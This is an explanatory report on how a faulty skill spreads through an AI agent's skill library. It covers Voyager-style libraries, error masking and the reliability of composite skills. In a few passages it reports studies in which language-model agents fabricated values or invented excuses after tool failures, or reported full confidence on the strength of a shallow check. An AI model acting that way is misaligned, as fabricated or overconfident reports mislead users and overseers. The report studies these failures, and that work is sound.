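# How a faulty skill spreads through an AI agent's skill library, and where the blame falls

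## How agents build skills out of other skills

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing an action, such as running code or opening a file, receiving the result, and then choosing the next action. Without memory beyond the current task, an agent that worked out how to convert a spreadsheet yesterday has to work it out again today. Many agents therefore keep a *skill library*, a store of procedures they can reuse across tasks.

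*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) describes a skill as a reusable procedure that an agent can call later. Li surveyed 124 papers, 2 from 2023 and 103 from 2026, and found that researchers used the word for at least six kinds of thing, including program code, written advice and small sets of extra model weights. Here, a *skill* is a reusable procedure, stored as executable code or written instructions, that an agent can use in later tasks.

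A skill library is most useful when the agent builds new skills out of old ones. Once it has a working procedure for smelting iron, it can write a pickaxe-making procedure in a few lines by calling the older skill to do the smelting. But the new procedure then depends on the smelting procedure being correct. Unlike a single wrong answer, a faulty skill can do damage every time something uses it.

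### One turn of Voyager's cycle

The historical starting point is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Wang, Xie and colleagues (*VOYAGER*, 2023) built it on GPT-4, which is many generations behind today's models, but Voyager's learning cycle is still the easiest to follow from start to finish.

At the start of each cycle, GPT-4 receives a description of the agent's inventory, nearby blocks, health and position, along with lists of the tasks the agent has completed and failed. Its prompt includes an instruction to propose a new task that is not too hard, and it outputs a short phrase naming one, such as smelting some iron.

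Voyager then searches its library. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, writes a general suggestion for tackling the task. Voyager converts that suggestion and the latest feedback from the game into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and fetches the five skills whose descriptions have the most similar embeddings.

With those five skills in its prompt, GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task. The prompt also contains functions that the researchers supplied by hand, such as `mineBlock`, `craftItem` and `smeltItem`. In it, they instruct GPT-4 to reuse all these programs as much as possible and to keep the new function generic, because later functions will build on it.

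Running the function in the game produces two kinds of feedback: progress messages (for example, that the agent is two planks short) and error messages from the code interpreter. A second instance of GPT-4, the critic, then checks whether the agent has completed the task. If the critic finds that it hasn't, it provides advice and GPT-4 tries again. After four failed rounds, Voyager marks the task as failed and moves on.

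If the critic approves, Voyager stores the function. GPT-3.5 writes a description of at most six sentences from the code alone, and later searches use the embedding of that description to find the function. A skill that works only some of the time therefore gets much the same kind of description as one that always works.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with. Without the skill library, its progress tended to level off.

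### Where a wrong skill gets in

In the pseudocode that Wang and colleagues published, the critic's verdict alone decides whether a function enters the library. Even a function that causes an interpreter error is stored if the critic approves the result. The critic receives the task, some general advice about it, and the agent's state after the run, but not the code or the inventory from before the run.

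The worked examples in the critic's prompt show the weakness. In one, the task is to kill a zombie, the final inventory contains rotten flesh, and the right answer is "success". An agent still carrying rotten flesh from an earlier fight would also pass. In another, wheat and farmland nearby count as proof that the agent planted a seed. A function that doesn't work can pass such a check if the world happens to look right when it stops. The library then gains a *false-positive skill*, one that the check accepted although it is wrong.

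One skill printed in the paper's appendix, `craftWoodenPlanks`, appears to be an example of this. It searches the inventory for a log and records the type of wood. If it finds no log, it calls another skill, `mineWoodLog`, to get one. But it doesn't check the inventory again after that call, so the wood type is still undefined when it requests planks, and the request fails. The function works only if the agent already has a log when it starts. How the skill was accepted has to be inferred, but one obvious explanation is that the pseudocode resets the world only once, at the start, so a log mined during a failed round is still there in the next.

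A second printed skill, `smeltFiveRawIron`, is a milder case. It checks for a furnace and calls `craftFurnace` if there is none, but it assumes coal is available, although GPT-4 had been prompted not to make strong assumptions about the inventory.

As a precaution, Wang and colleagues instructed the task-proposing model to avoid tasks whose success cannot be verified from the agent's status, such as placing torches. Although the critic was fallible, removing it reduced the number of items discovered by 73%. In their example of a critic's mistake, the critic missed a success because it did not recognize spider string as evidence of a beaten spider. That kind of mistake wastes rounds and may lose a good skill, but it does not add a faulty one to the library.

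### Calling, copying and reading together

*Externalization in LLM Agents*, a 2026 review, sorts composition by the order in which skills run. Its categories are serial execution, parallel division of labor, conditional routing, and a higher-level skill that invokes sub-skills. For following a fault, it is more useful to sort by where the lower skill's content sits when the upper skill runs, and there are three possibilities.

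The upper skill may **call** the lower one. It then contains the lower skill's name but not its code, which the runtime looks up when it reaches that line. `craftWoodenPlanks` calls `mineWoodLog` this way. Several current systems also use references. *SkillCraft* (2026) gives agents a library of checked code skills that they can save, retrieve, list and execute. Executing a stored skill runs it as though it were a single tool. In *LACUNA* (2026), a skill is an ordinary program function with fixed input and output types. If the agent writes a new version, the new definition hides the old one, and later calls go to the new version. *Omni-IO Skills* (2026) has three levels of skills, and the system repeatedly replaces high-level skills with the lower-level skills they need until it can execute every step. This expansion happens at planning time, so it differs slightly from an ordinary function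 call, but the upper skill still refers to the lower ones instead of containing copies of them.

The upper skill may instead **copy** the lower skill's code, and later changes to the original then don't affect the copy. Copying is common when agents can read the source. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write control programs for simulated robots. The agents could draw on a general library of 30 skills and, in the comparison of models, on scripts written by human experts as well. When the source was readable, the agents copied scripts into their own programs. Chen and colleagues traced each line of the first drafts to its origin, and in the seven model settings whose figures they spell out, only 4% to 24% of the lines were new. The rest matched library code word for word. In a smaller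 set of runs, they hid the source and left only the documentation. The programs then called scripts by name, and the runtime found them.

Third, the agent can **read several written skills together** and act on the combination. The skills are all in the model's context, the text it has in front of it while it works, and none of them runs another.

The Agent Skills format usually works this way. A skill is a folder with a file called `SKILL.md`, which holds a name, a description and instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. At startup the agent loads only the names and descriptions. When a task matches a description, the agent loads that skill's whole instruction file and opens the other files as needed. Anthropic developed the format and released it as an open standard in December 2025. In its launch announcement that October, *Introducing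 Claude Skills*, Anthropic said that skills "stack together", with the model picking and coordinating the ones it needs. By April 2026 Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* listed 33 products that support the format, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Reading together is probably now the most common of the three forms in products people use.

It is also the hardest to observe. Agent Skills' *Specification* has metadata fields for such things as license and compatibility, but none for naming the other skills that a skill relies on. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.43 million public skills and found that 8.92% depended directly on another skill, while only 1.40% had any field that could declare a dependency, whether on a skill, a software package or an outside service. The links are mostly buried in prose and scripts. Even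 when an author has declared a skill and an agent has loaded it, the skill may have no effect, because nothing stops the model from skipping a step, as *LACUNA* points out. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds that because the agent loads a document whole, no one can observe which of its instructions a given run used.

Skills can combine these forms, as when a written skill includes a script that the agent runs. People share written skills by copying them. Jia and colleagues cite a complaint from Claude Code users that these copies are snapshots with no record of their original repository, path or version.

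### A library of three skills

The remaining terms are easiest to define on an example. Take a small invented library in the style of Voyager's, with three skills that the agent wrote in this order:

- `gatherFuel` collects something to burn.
- `smeltIron` calls `gatherFuel`, then turns raw iron into ingots, burning whatever fuel the agent holds.
- `craftIronPickaxe` calls `smeltIron` for three ingots, then makes the tool.

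The library can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each skill to the one it calls. The skills form a straight line, `craftIronPickaxe` → `smeltIron` → `gatherFuel`. Each skill also has an arrow to a function that came with the system: `craftIronPickaxe` to `craftItem`, `smeltIron` to `smeltItem`, and `gatherFuel` to `mineBlock`. Real libraries branch far more, and some systems, such as Programmatic Skill Networks, restructure their libraries by editing the graph.

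`gatherFuel` is a *primitive skill*, which means it is low in the hierarchy and other skills use it. Wang and colleagues also use the word "primitive" for hand-written functions like `mineBlock`. This report calls those *built-in* primitives. A primitive skill without that label is one the agent learned, possibly incorrectly. `smeltIron` and `craftIronPickaxe` are *composite skills* because each uses at least one other skill. `smeltIron` is a *caller* of `gatherFuel` because it uses that skill directly. The *dependents* of `gatherFuel` are all the skills that use it, either directly or through other skills, so they include both `smeltIron` and `craftIronPickaxe`. A skill's *fan-in* is its number of callers. `gatherFuel` has two dependents and a fan-in of one. If the agent later wrote a meat-cooking skill that called `gatherFuel`, it would have three dependents and a fan-in of two.

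Suppose `gatherFuel` mines coal if it can find any, but otherwise collects cobblestone and treats it as fuel. Cobblestone does not burn in Minecraft, but Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 tended to use it as fuel. When the agent first wrote the skill, there was coal nearby, so the final inventory contained coal and the *verifier* approved. This made `gatherFuel` a false-positive skill from the start. A verifier decides whether a task succeeded and whether the new skill may go into the library. In Voyager it is the critic; Li's table of systems also includes unit tests, rewards from the environment, and models that score against a rubric.

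Software engineers distinguish between a fault, an error and a failure, all of which might be called "the bug" in everyday speech. The *fault* is the mistake in the skill, here the cobblestone line. The *error* is the wrong state that the fault produces when it runs, here an agent standing at the furnace with a pile of stone and no fuel. The *failure* is the visibly wrong task outcome, here the missing pickaxe. A fault can sit in the library for a long time before it causes an error, and an error need not lead to a failure. If the agent has some coal left over from an earlier trip, `gatherFuel` can collect only cobblestone and `smeltIron` will burn the old coal, so the agent still gets its pickaxe. This is *masking*, where the fault is present, and may even run, but the outcome still looks right.

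An agent can also produce the same effect deliberately, by writing a *workaround*. Suppose the furnace stays cold once, so the agent adds a few lines to `smeltIron` that chop down a tree and burn the planks. These lines compensate for the fault in `gatherFuel` but don't fix it.

The most useful evidence for finding the cause of a failure is a *call trace*, a record of which skills ran, in what order, and with what state before and after each. For the missing pickaxe, it would show that `craftIronPickaxe` called `smeltIron`, which called `gatherFuel`, and that `gatherFuel` finished with more cobblestone than before and no coal. For written skills, the nearest equivalent is a log of the agent's actions. It records which files the agent opened but not which instructions it followed, for the reason Ge and colleagues give.

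*Credit assignment*, a term from learning theory, is the problem of deciding which of many contributing parts deserves the credit or blame for an outcome. *Fault localization* is the narrower engineering task of finding the part of a program or skill library that caused a failure. Here the correct answer to both is `gatherFuel`, two calls below the skill the agent was trying to use.

A person could find the cobblestone line in three short functions in about a minute. This is harder for an agent with hundreds of skills, most of which it wrote many tasks ago. How much harder depends on how a wrong primitive like `gatherFuel` affects the skills built on it, and whether a later failure in one of those skills shows that the primitive is at fault.

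## How a fault passes from a skill to its callers, and when it stays hidden

The cobblestone line in `gatherFuel` makes the agent lose a pickaxe only if several things happen in the same run, and often one of them doesn't. Software testers have a standard way of describing this sequence. In *PIE*, Voas (1992) proposed estimating three probabilities for any part of a program: that the part runs (execution), that it affects the program's data (infection), and that the affected data changes the output (propagation).

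### From the faulty line to the missing pickaxe

*Execution* means that the faulty line runs. `gatherFuel` reaches the cobblestone line only when it finds no coal, so an agent that always has coal nearby can call the skill a hundred times without running that line.

*Infection* means that the faulty line leaves the state different from what correct code would have left. It usually does, because the agent ends up holding stone when it should be holding wood or coal. But in a desert with neither stone nor trees in reach, the faulty line collects nothing, and a corrected line that looked for wood would leave the agent in the same state.

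*Propagation* means that the wrong state changes the outcome. The error propagates if the agent reaches the furnace with no fuel, but not if leftover coal masks it.

Since all three have to happen in one run, the chance of a visible failure is a product:

P(failure) = P(execution) × P(infection, given execution) × P(propagation, given infection)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is no coal nearby on 20% of runs, the cobblestone line leaves the agent short of fuel on 90% of those, and the agent has no spare coal on half of the runs where it is short. Then 9 runs in 100 fail (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09). A verifier that checks one run will accept the skill 91% of the time. One that requires three clean runs in a row will still accept it about 75% of the time, if the runs are independent.

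In a skill library, the outcome that counts depends on the skill being tested. When someone tests `gatherFuel` alone, the outcome is the fuel in the inventory, so a pile of cobblestone is a visible failure. When they test `craftIronPickaxe`, the outcome is a pickaxe, so the error is visible only if it passes from `gatherFuel` into `smeltIron` and from there into `craftIronPickaxe`. It can disappear at either step.

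### What the caller receives

An error can cross a boundary between skills in several forms, some much easier to spot than others.

The most obvious way for a fault to pass from a skill to its caller is through an *exception*. The lower skill stops partway and raises an error, and unless the caller has code to catch it, the caller stops too. In *Ripples of a Mutation*, Du, Palepu and Jones (2024) planted 43,577 small artificial faults in ten open-source Java projects, one at a time, and followed them through 1.1 million test runs. The faulty function exited abnormally, typically with an exception, in 25% to 53% of the failing runs they examined, depending on the project. In many of those runs, the exception came from a check that the developers wrote into the program, and the run ended before the test compared any results.

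A skill can also hide a failure from its callers by catching an exception and carrying on. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes a Minecraft agent whose skills call one another. The system repairs these skills after a failed task. The `ensureFlint` skill had a fallback for when the built-in `mineBlock` function was unavailable. The fallback tried to walk to some gravel and dig it up directly. If the walk failed, the code posted a message in the game's chat and tried to dig anyway. The system repaired the skill by deleting the fallback and raising an error instead.

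A fault can also pass to a caller through a *wrong return value*. Suppose `gatherFuel` is supposed to return the amount of fuel it collected, but it mines five blocks of cobblestone and returns 5. Because 5 is a plausible amount, `smeltIron` continues as if it had five pieces of fuel.

Many Minecraft skills return nothing useful, and their callers rely instead on the changes they make to the world. A skill's *postcondition* is a statement of what should be true when the skill finishes, and a skill can finish normally without meeting it. This happens with the cobblestone fault in the example library, where `gatherFuel` finishes without an error but the inventory contains no fuel.

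With a *parameter mismatch*, each skill may look correct on its own. Suppose `smeltIron` passes the number 3 to request enough fuel for three ingots, but `gatherFuel` collects three pieces of fuel. This does no harm while the agent has coal, because one lump smelts eight items. If the agent runs out of coal and gathers sticks instead, three sticks smelt only one ingot.

Written skills that an agent reads together have no such boundary. If one skill's instructions contain a wrong conversion factor, the result is a wrong number in a file or in the model's context, formatted just like a correct one.

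### The parent that smelted without enough fuel

A real case much like the invented one occurred in the Minecraft agent of Shi and colleagues. Its skill `ensureRawIronAndFuel` called a lower skill, `ensureFuel`, and then mined and smelted iron. `ensureFuel` sometimes returned with too little fuel. The calling skill didn't check the amount before continuing, so the later smelting steps failed.

The published code change shows how the shortfall arose. The old `ensureFuel` tried to get coal, charcoal, oak logs and birch logs in turn, and returned as soon as one attempt succeeded, without checking whether it had collected as much as the parent needed. The repaired code also waits for its helper function to finish, which the old code didn't do. This may have been a second problem, because JavaScript treats the placeholder for an unfinished result as true. If the helper ran in the background in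 both versions, the old `ensureFuel` returned after only starting to look for coal.

The system repaired both skills. The new `ensureFuel` adds up what it collects, keeps collecting until it has enough, and raises an error if it runs out of options. The new parent counts the coal and charcoal after the call and, if there is too little, calls `ensureFuel` again for the difference.

Shi and colleagues blame both skills, which seems right. The parent's new check counts only coal and charcoal, but the old `ensureFuel` also accepted logs, which do burn in a Minecraft furnace. So the skills defined "fuel" differently and had no agreed quantity. A reviewer reading either one alone could easily have passed it.

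Shi and colleagues sorted 1,059 repair records from all their runs by the kind of error the system had diagnosed.

| Kind of error | Share of records | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong count of resources | 49.9% | Within one skill |
| Misuse of a programming interface | 27.8% | Within one skill |
| Missing precondition | 24.3% | Within one skill |
| Missing defensive check | 23.2% | Within one skill |
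| Placement or movement | 21.0% | Within one skill |
| Wrong return value | 8.8% | Between skills |
| Unmet postcondition | 6.1% | Between skills |
| Parameter mismatch | 2.2% | Between skills |
| Reference to a function that doesn't exist | 0.3% | Within one skill |

The three kinds of error between skills add up to 17.1%, but one record can carry several labels, so the share of records with at least one of these errors is between 8.8% and 17.1%.

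Even that range is rough, because the labels come from the system's own diagnoses, which a language model makes by working down the call trace. If a diagnosis stops one level too high, it records a lower skill's shortfall as the caller's bad arithmetic. The system also edited more than one skill in 57% of repair episodes when it ran on GPT-5-mini, and in 81% when it ran on the weaker Qwen3-Coder-Next. Either boundary problems are more common than the labels suggest, or the system often edits skills that had nothing wrong with them, and the records don't show which.

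More importantly, the table records a repair only when a task fails, so it leaves out any fault that never caused a task to fail, even one that ran a hundred times.

### How an error disappears on the way up

Testers call it *failed error propagation* when a fault executes and corrupts the state but the output is still correct. Masking is a broader term that also covers wrong outputs that nobody checks.

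A fault stays hidden most simply when a later step overwrites the wrong value. A later step can also discard the information that made the value wrong. *Conditional Entropy and Failed Error Propagation in Software Testing* (Hierons, 2017) gives the example of a program that computes 3,248,943 instead of 7. If the next line uses only whether the number is odd or even, the mistake doesn't affect the result, because both numbers are odd.

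Whether a fault reaches the caller can depend on the input. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) describes a function that multiplies its input by 3 when it should add 2, then returns the remainder after dividing by 4. With an input of 4, it returns 0 instead of 2, and a test catches the fault. With an input of 5, the intermediate value is 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the test passes.

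The information a step discards, which Hierons calls *squeeziness*, is the entropy of its input minus the entropy of its output. The entropy of a value, in bits, is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. If the agent's fuel count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 7, its entropy is 3 bits. If `smeltIron` only checks whether there is any fuel, the result carries about 0.54 bits and the other 2.46 are lost. A count of 2 that should have been 5 gives the same result, so the check hides the error.

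Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation*, tested how often errors vanish this way. They used 30 C programs: 17 toy programs, ten functions from the statistics package R, and three from an econometrics library. They made small changes to each program, one at a time, and ran the changed and original versions on 5,000 random inputs. For each input, they compared the two versions' states right after the changed statement, then compared their outputs. If the states differed but the outputs matched, the error had disappeared before reaching the output.

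Across 7.14 million test cases, this affected one test in ten on average. Hierons, who worked on the study, says the figure can reach 60% for some programs. Two of the five measures of information loss the researchers tried had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the actual rate, so the theory seems to identify the cause.

By contrast, Jahangirova and colleagues found no masked errors when they studied real faults. They took 386 bugs that developers had fixed in six Java projects, generated 258,372 runs of the faulty functions, and compared the faulty and fixed versions step by step. In 54% of the runs the fault had an effect outside the function, and in the rest it never corrupted the state. One reason for the lack of masking is that in about a third of the functions, the bug fix changed a return statement or added an early exit, which left little or no code after the fault to hide it.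 When the researchers planted artificial faults in functions from the same projects, 3.7% of runs masked the error. Artificial faults may therefore exaggerate how much masking happens inside a single function.

But the result changed when they ran a whole program, Closure Compiler, which shrinks JavaScript code. They gave it real JavaScript files and compared the final output with and without each bug. The files triggered 22 of the program's bugs, in 528 runs. In 60 of those runs (11.4%), the bug corrupted something inside the program but the output was still right. I would not generalize from that percentage, because 41 of the 60 runs came from one bug and 18 of the 22 bugs were never masked this way.

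The two findings fit together if masking depends on how much happens between the fault and the check. Testing a primitive skill alone is like testing a single function, while testing a composite skill by its end result is more like testing Closure Compiler. If so, the best time to catch an error in `gatherFuel` is when it returns, before `smeltIron` and `craftIronPickaxe` can mask the error. Jahangirova and colleagues likewise recommend checking intermediate results when testing a whole system.

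An error can also persist to the end and go unnoticed if the test doesn't check the part of the state that is wrong. Du and colleagues make this check a fourth condition, which they call *revealing*. In their example, a subscription account has 10 in its wallet. A method charges 10 for the month and activates the membership, but a planted fault then deactivates it because the wallet is at zero. The test checks only that the charge succeeded and that the wallet is empty, so it passes even though the customer has paid for an inactive membership.

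In the experiments, when a fault corrupted the state but stayed hidden, it was usually because the corruption reached the end of the test without making it fail. Once a fault had corrupted the state, the corruption reached the end of the test in 85% to 93% of runs, depending on the project. In nine of the ten projects, the test then failed in 60% to 95% of those runs. In the tenth, a library for reading command-line input, it failed in only about 29%.

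Some planted faults delete a call to a function that returns nothing and exists only for its side effects. These faults are especially similar to a skill that silently fails to do its job. About 58% of the runs with such a deletion ended in a visibly different state, but only 14% failed the test. Most Minecraft skills also exist for their side effects, and a critic like Voyager's, which checks the agent's status after the run, can miss the same sort of omission. Agents can also choose a coarse check themselves. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, models called a verification tool that had checked only timing, accepted its approval and reported full confidence.

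Finally, an error can stay hidden because the agent recovers from it during the run. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave data-analysis agents small tables and altered what their tools returned, but not the tables themselves. In one task, a tool attached the highest revenue to the wrong store. With a GPT model in three agent frameworks, the agent noticed or rechecked the altered result and still reached the right answer in 15% to 33% of the runs where it received one. This is good for the user, but the final answer is the same as it would have been with a sound tool, so the tool keeps its good record unless someone reads the log.

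### Whether language models notice a wrong result

An agent that runs a stored skill and reads the result is in effect using a tool, so experiments with faulty tools give some idea of how often an agent would catch a false-positive skill while using it.

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of tools that go wrong without an error message. Among other tests, models were given a deliberately broken calculator. They often accepted its answers, though a short warning in the prompt helped.

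Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran a larger test on agents in the middle of a task. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in areas such as files, trading and travel bookings. In each faulty trial, Kraishan introduced one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a plausible but wrong value. The wrong value might be a number changed by 20% to 60%, or a list with an item missing.

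The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a wrong value, and 26.8% of trials where the tool call had worked. Some of the 58.8% is therefore probably general suspicion rather than detection. Kraishan scored what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as a miss.

An instruction to check every tool result made no difference for the two models that received it, unlike the warning in *Tools Fail*. Kraishan suggests that this is because the models in *Tools Fail* only had to judge one output on request, while the newer models had to notice something odd while carrying out a plan. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act, noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts.

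The wrong values had little effect on the final state, which matched that of a clean run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% between two clean runs. But Kraishan altered only the value the agent read and left the underlying environment correct. The cobblestone fault changes the inventory itself, so there is less reason to expect the same result.

Tao and Yin found much larger losses in data analysis, where the value a tool returns is often the answer itself. Across 118 tasks, altered results cut the GPT agents' success by 26 to 39 percentage points, from 92–99% to 59–67%. On 34 numerical tasks in one framework, success fell from 100% to 32% for GPT-5.4-mini but only to 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the models in these experiments is among the strongest available in late 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

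Models seem much more likely to answer dishonestly when a tool reports success but returns an unusable value. Sethi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built 1,024 test items in which a tool always returned something unusable. When the status field read "error", the models never gave a dishonest answer, meaning one that asserted an unsupported value or invented an excuse for declining. When it read "ok" but the value was unusable, for example empty, stale or garbled, the share of dishonest answers rose as high as 45.3%. Requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. This worked far better than Kraishan's general instruction, though Kraishan's bad values were plausible, while Sethi's could be recognized as unusable on inspection.

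A faulty stored skill is harder to check than a tool that fails once. Tao and Yin found that if only the first result was wrong, trying again helped because the second attempt could reach clean data. When they corrupted later results too, agents sometimes checked and still adopted the wrong answer. A faulty skill is more like the repeated case, because an agent that checks `gatherFuel` by running it again in the same place will get more cobblestone.

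### Why a passing composite does not certify its primitives

If `craftIronPickaxe` passes its test, `smeltIron` and `gatherFuel` may still be faulty, even though the pickaxe needed both. The pass shows only that no fault caused a failure the verifier could detect on that run. The cobblestone line may not have run, or spare coal may have hidden its fault.

The invented numbers from earlier show that a passing run is weak evidence that a skill is correct. Suppose there is a 20% chance that `gatherFuel` is faulty, and that a faulty version causes a visible failure on 9% of runs, while a correct version always passes. After one pass, the chance that the skill is faulty is (0.2 × 0.91) / (0.2 × 0.91 + 0.8), or about 18.5%. After ten passes, it is still about 9%.

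Even that assumes that circumstances vary independently from run to run. An agent that keeps working near the same coal seam is repeating one test, and the tenth pass adds almost nothing to the evidence from the first. A composite also tests its primitives only on the inputs it passes them. `craftIronPickaxe` always calls `smeltIron` for three ingots, so it can keep succeeding without exposing that `smeltIron` fails at thirty.

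Masked successes can also delay the repair of a faulty skill. The system of Shi and colleagues keeps a running success rate for each skill and edits reliable skills less often, which protects good code from needless changes. It will also edit a faulty primitive less often if the fault rarely shows.

### How a workaround hides the fault further

When the furnace finally stays cold, the agent may add code to `smeltIron`, and it matters a lot whether that code reports the problem or compensates for it.

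In an example from Shi and colleagues, their system repaired `craftWoodenPickaxe` by adding a check after its call to `ensureCraftingTable`. If there is still no crafting table, `craftWoodenPickaxe` stops with an error that names `ensureCraftingTable`, so the failure is reported at the call where it occurred.

The parent's half of the `ensureFuel` repair compensates for a fuel shortfall. It reports the shortfall in the game's chat, requests more fuel and continues. Because the system also repaired `ensureFuel`, this code should now rarely be needed. If the system had edited only the parent, the parent would probably have started to pass while `ensureFuel` went on returning too little fuel to its other callers, and the passing task would have given no one a reason to look further.

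In the example library, the workaround is the code that chops down a tree when the furnace has no fuel. If it succeeds nine times in ten, the cobblestone line still runs and corrupts the inventory as often as before, but the chance that the error propagates falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The failure rate drops from 9 runs in 100 to 9 in 1,000, so the agent would wait an average of about 111 runs for a failure instead of about 11.

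The workaround protects only the skills that call `smeltIron`. If the agent later writes a meat-cooking skill that calls `gatherFuel` directly, that skill will receive cobblestone at the old rate. By then `gatherFuel` will have a long record of successful smelting, while the meat-cooking skill will be new. Removing the fault then may also disrupt callers that have adapted to it.

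## How many skills one fault can damage

The damage from a fault depends partly on how many calls a composite skill makes and on how many composites use the faulty skill.

### Long chains of calls

Suppose a composite needs n calls to succeed, each call succeeds with probability r, and the calls are independent. Then:

P(composite succeeds) = r^n

Engineers call this reliability in series, because the parts behave like lamps on a single circuit, where one dead bulb darkens them all.

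If a composite has three layers of calls, with each skill making three calls and the lowest layer calling primitives, running it takes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 primitive calls. If each succeeds 98% of the time, the composite succeeds with probability 0.98^27, or about 58%. A fourth layer would raise the number of calls to 81 and lower the chance of success to about 19%.

Small improvements in primitive skills can make a composite skill much more reliable. With 27 calls, raising r from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the composite's success rate from 58% to 76%, and raising it to 0.999 increases the rate to 97%. For the composite to work 95% of the time, primitive calls can fail only about once in every 500.

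*SkillCraft* contains some evidence of this effect. In its tests, deeper hierarchies of automatically generated skills spread more errors and took more work to debug, even though each skill usually ran successfully. Shallow libraries of well-tested skills performed better. But the standard for a successful run was weak. The check rejects a skill's output if more than half of the fields are unknown, empty or zero, so a skill that leaves 40% of its fields blank can pass. The r that matters to a caller is the chance of a *correct* result, which may be well below the chance of a completed run.

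### One fault shared by many skills

A fault in a primitive skill can damage every skill that depends on it, directly or through other skills. The primitive's fan-in counts only its direct callers, so it can be far lower than the number of dependents. If 20 skills call `smeltIron` and only `smeltIron` calls `gatherFuel`, then `gatherFuel` has a fan-in of one and 21 dependents.

The size of the set at risk is an upper limit on how many callers the fault can break, since some may never run the faulty line and others may mask the error. The set leaves out skills that copied the faulty code, because copying code adds no arrow to the graph.

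Sharing a skill changes the pattern of failures even when the average failure rate stays the same. Suppose a library has 20 composites, each of which fails on 5% of days. If each has its own fault with its own trigger, they can fail on different days, but if all 20 call `gatherFuel`, they all fail on the same 5% of days, when there is no coal.

| | 20 separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
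| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nothing fails | 36% | 95% |
| Chance that all 20 fail | About 1 in 10^26 | 5% |
| Standard deviation of failures | 0.97 | 4.36 |

When the faults are separate, at least one composite fails on about two days in three, so the agent gets frequent, small warnings. A shared fault typically produces a long run of days without failures, then a day when every composite fails. On a day with coal, the agent learns no more about the shared fault from testing all 20 composites than from testing one.

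Real libraries fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two composites' failures, the variance of the daily total is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1 + 19ρ). A correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the variance compared with uncorrelated failures.

### When the independence assumption misleads

The same problem affects the calculation for a single composite. A skill with a success rate of 0.98 could fail at random on 2% of calls, wherever it is used, or it could always work in 98% of places and never work in the other 2%. If all 27 of the composite's calls go to that skill in the same place, the composite has a 58% chance of success if failures are random and a 98% chance if they depend on the place.

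So shared causes can make one composite more reliable than the formula r^n predicts, and also make simultaneous failures across the library much more likely. The formula is most trustworthy when a composite calls many different skills that fail for unrelated reasons, and least trustworthy when it repeats one call in a loop.

Calls can also interfere with each other. If the first ten calls to `gatherFuel` use up the nearby coal, the eleventh is more likely to reach the cobblestone line. A success rate measured on fresh worlds would then be too high for the later calls, and the composite could fail more often than the formula predicts.

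### How deep and how connected real libraries are

These calculations matter only if agents build skills on top of other skills. The evidence on that is patchy, because researchers count different things.

The most direct measurement comes from Programmatic Skill Networks, a Minecraft system whose developers, Shi and colleagues, tracked the share of skills with a fan-in above one. With GPT-5-mini, the share climbed to about 0.4, but this figure comes from a single run, which they call a "hero run", so it may be higher than typical. With the weaker Qwen3-Coder-Next, the share leveled off at 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across six runs.

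A few shared utilities, such as `setupCraftingTable` and `ensureResource`, have many callers, while most skills have one or none. In one run, the agent reused `ensureCraftingTable` 11 times. The library has only about 30 learned skills, so a fault in one of these utilities could affect a large part of it.

Some of this concentration is by design. After successful tasks, the system looks for duplicated code and proposes ways to restructure the library. Of 139 proposals, 60 would replace duplicated code with a call to an existing skill, and 48 would move a routine that several skills share into a new skill that they all call.

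Fan-in is a poor measure of how deeply skills are nested. The closest available figure is the average number of skills repaired after a failure, when the system repaired more than one. It was 2.7 with GPT-5-mini and 5.0 with Qwen3-Coder-Next. It is hard to interpret because five skills could be a chain of five or a parent with four children. Qwen3-Coder-Next, the weaker model, also had the flatter library, so its larger repairs probably don't reflect deeper nesting.

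Shi and colleagues also ran Voyager with the weaker model, and almost every skill in its library had a fan-in of zero, meaning no other skill called it. They attribute this to Voyager's flat library design, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Voyager's `craftWoodenPlanks` calls another learned skill. Some of the flatness comes from duplication, where skills contain their own copies of shared routines instead of calling a common skill. When Shi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reorganize a Voyager library of 58 skills, it produced 7 general skills and 20 thin wrappers, and left 38 skills unchanged.

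Hand-written libraries can be much more layered. *ODYSSEY* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave a Minecraft agent 40 primitive skills, which this report calls built-in, and 183 composite ones. The composites check prerequisites and call one another as needed. For example, `mineDiamond` calls `craftIronPickaxe` if the agent has no iron pickaxe. Every composite depends directly or indirectly on at least one primitive, so the average primitive has at least about 4.6 dependents.

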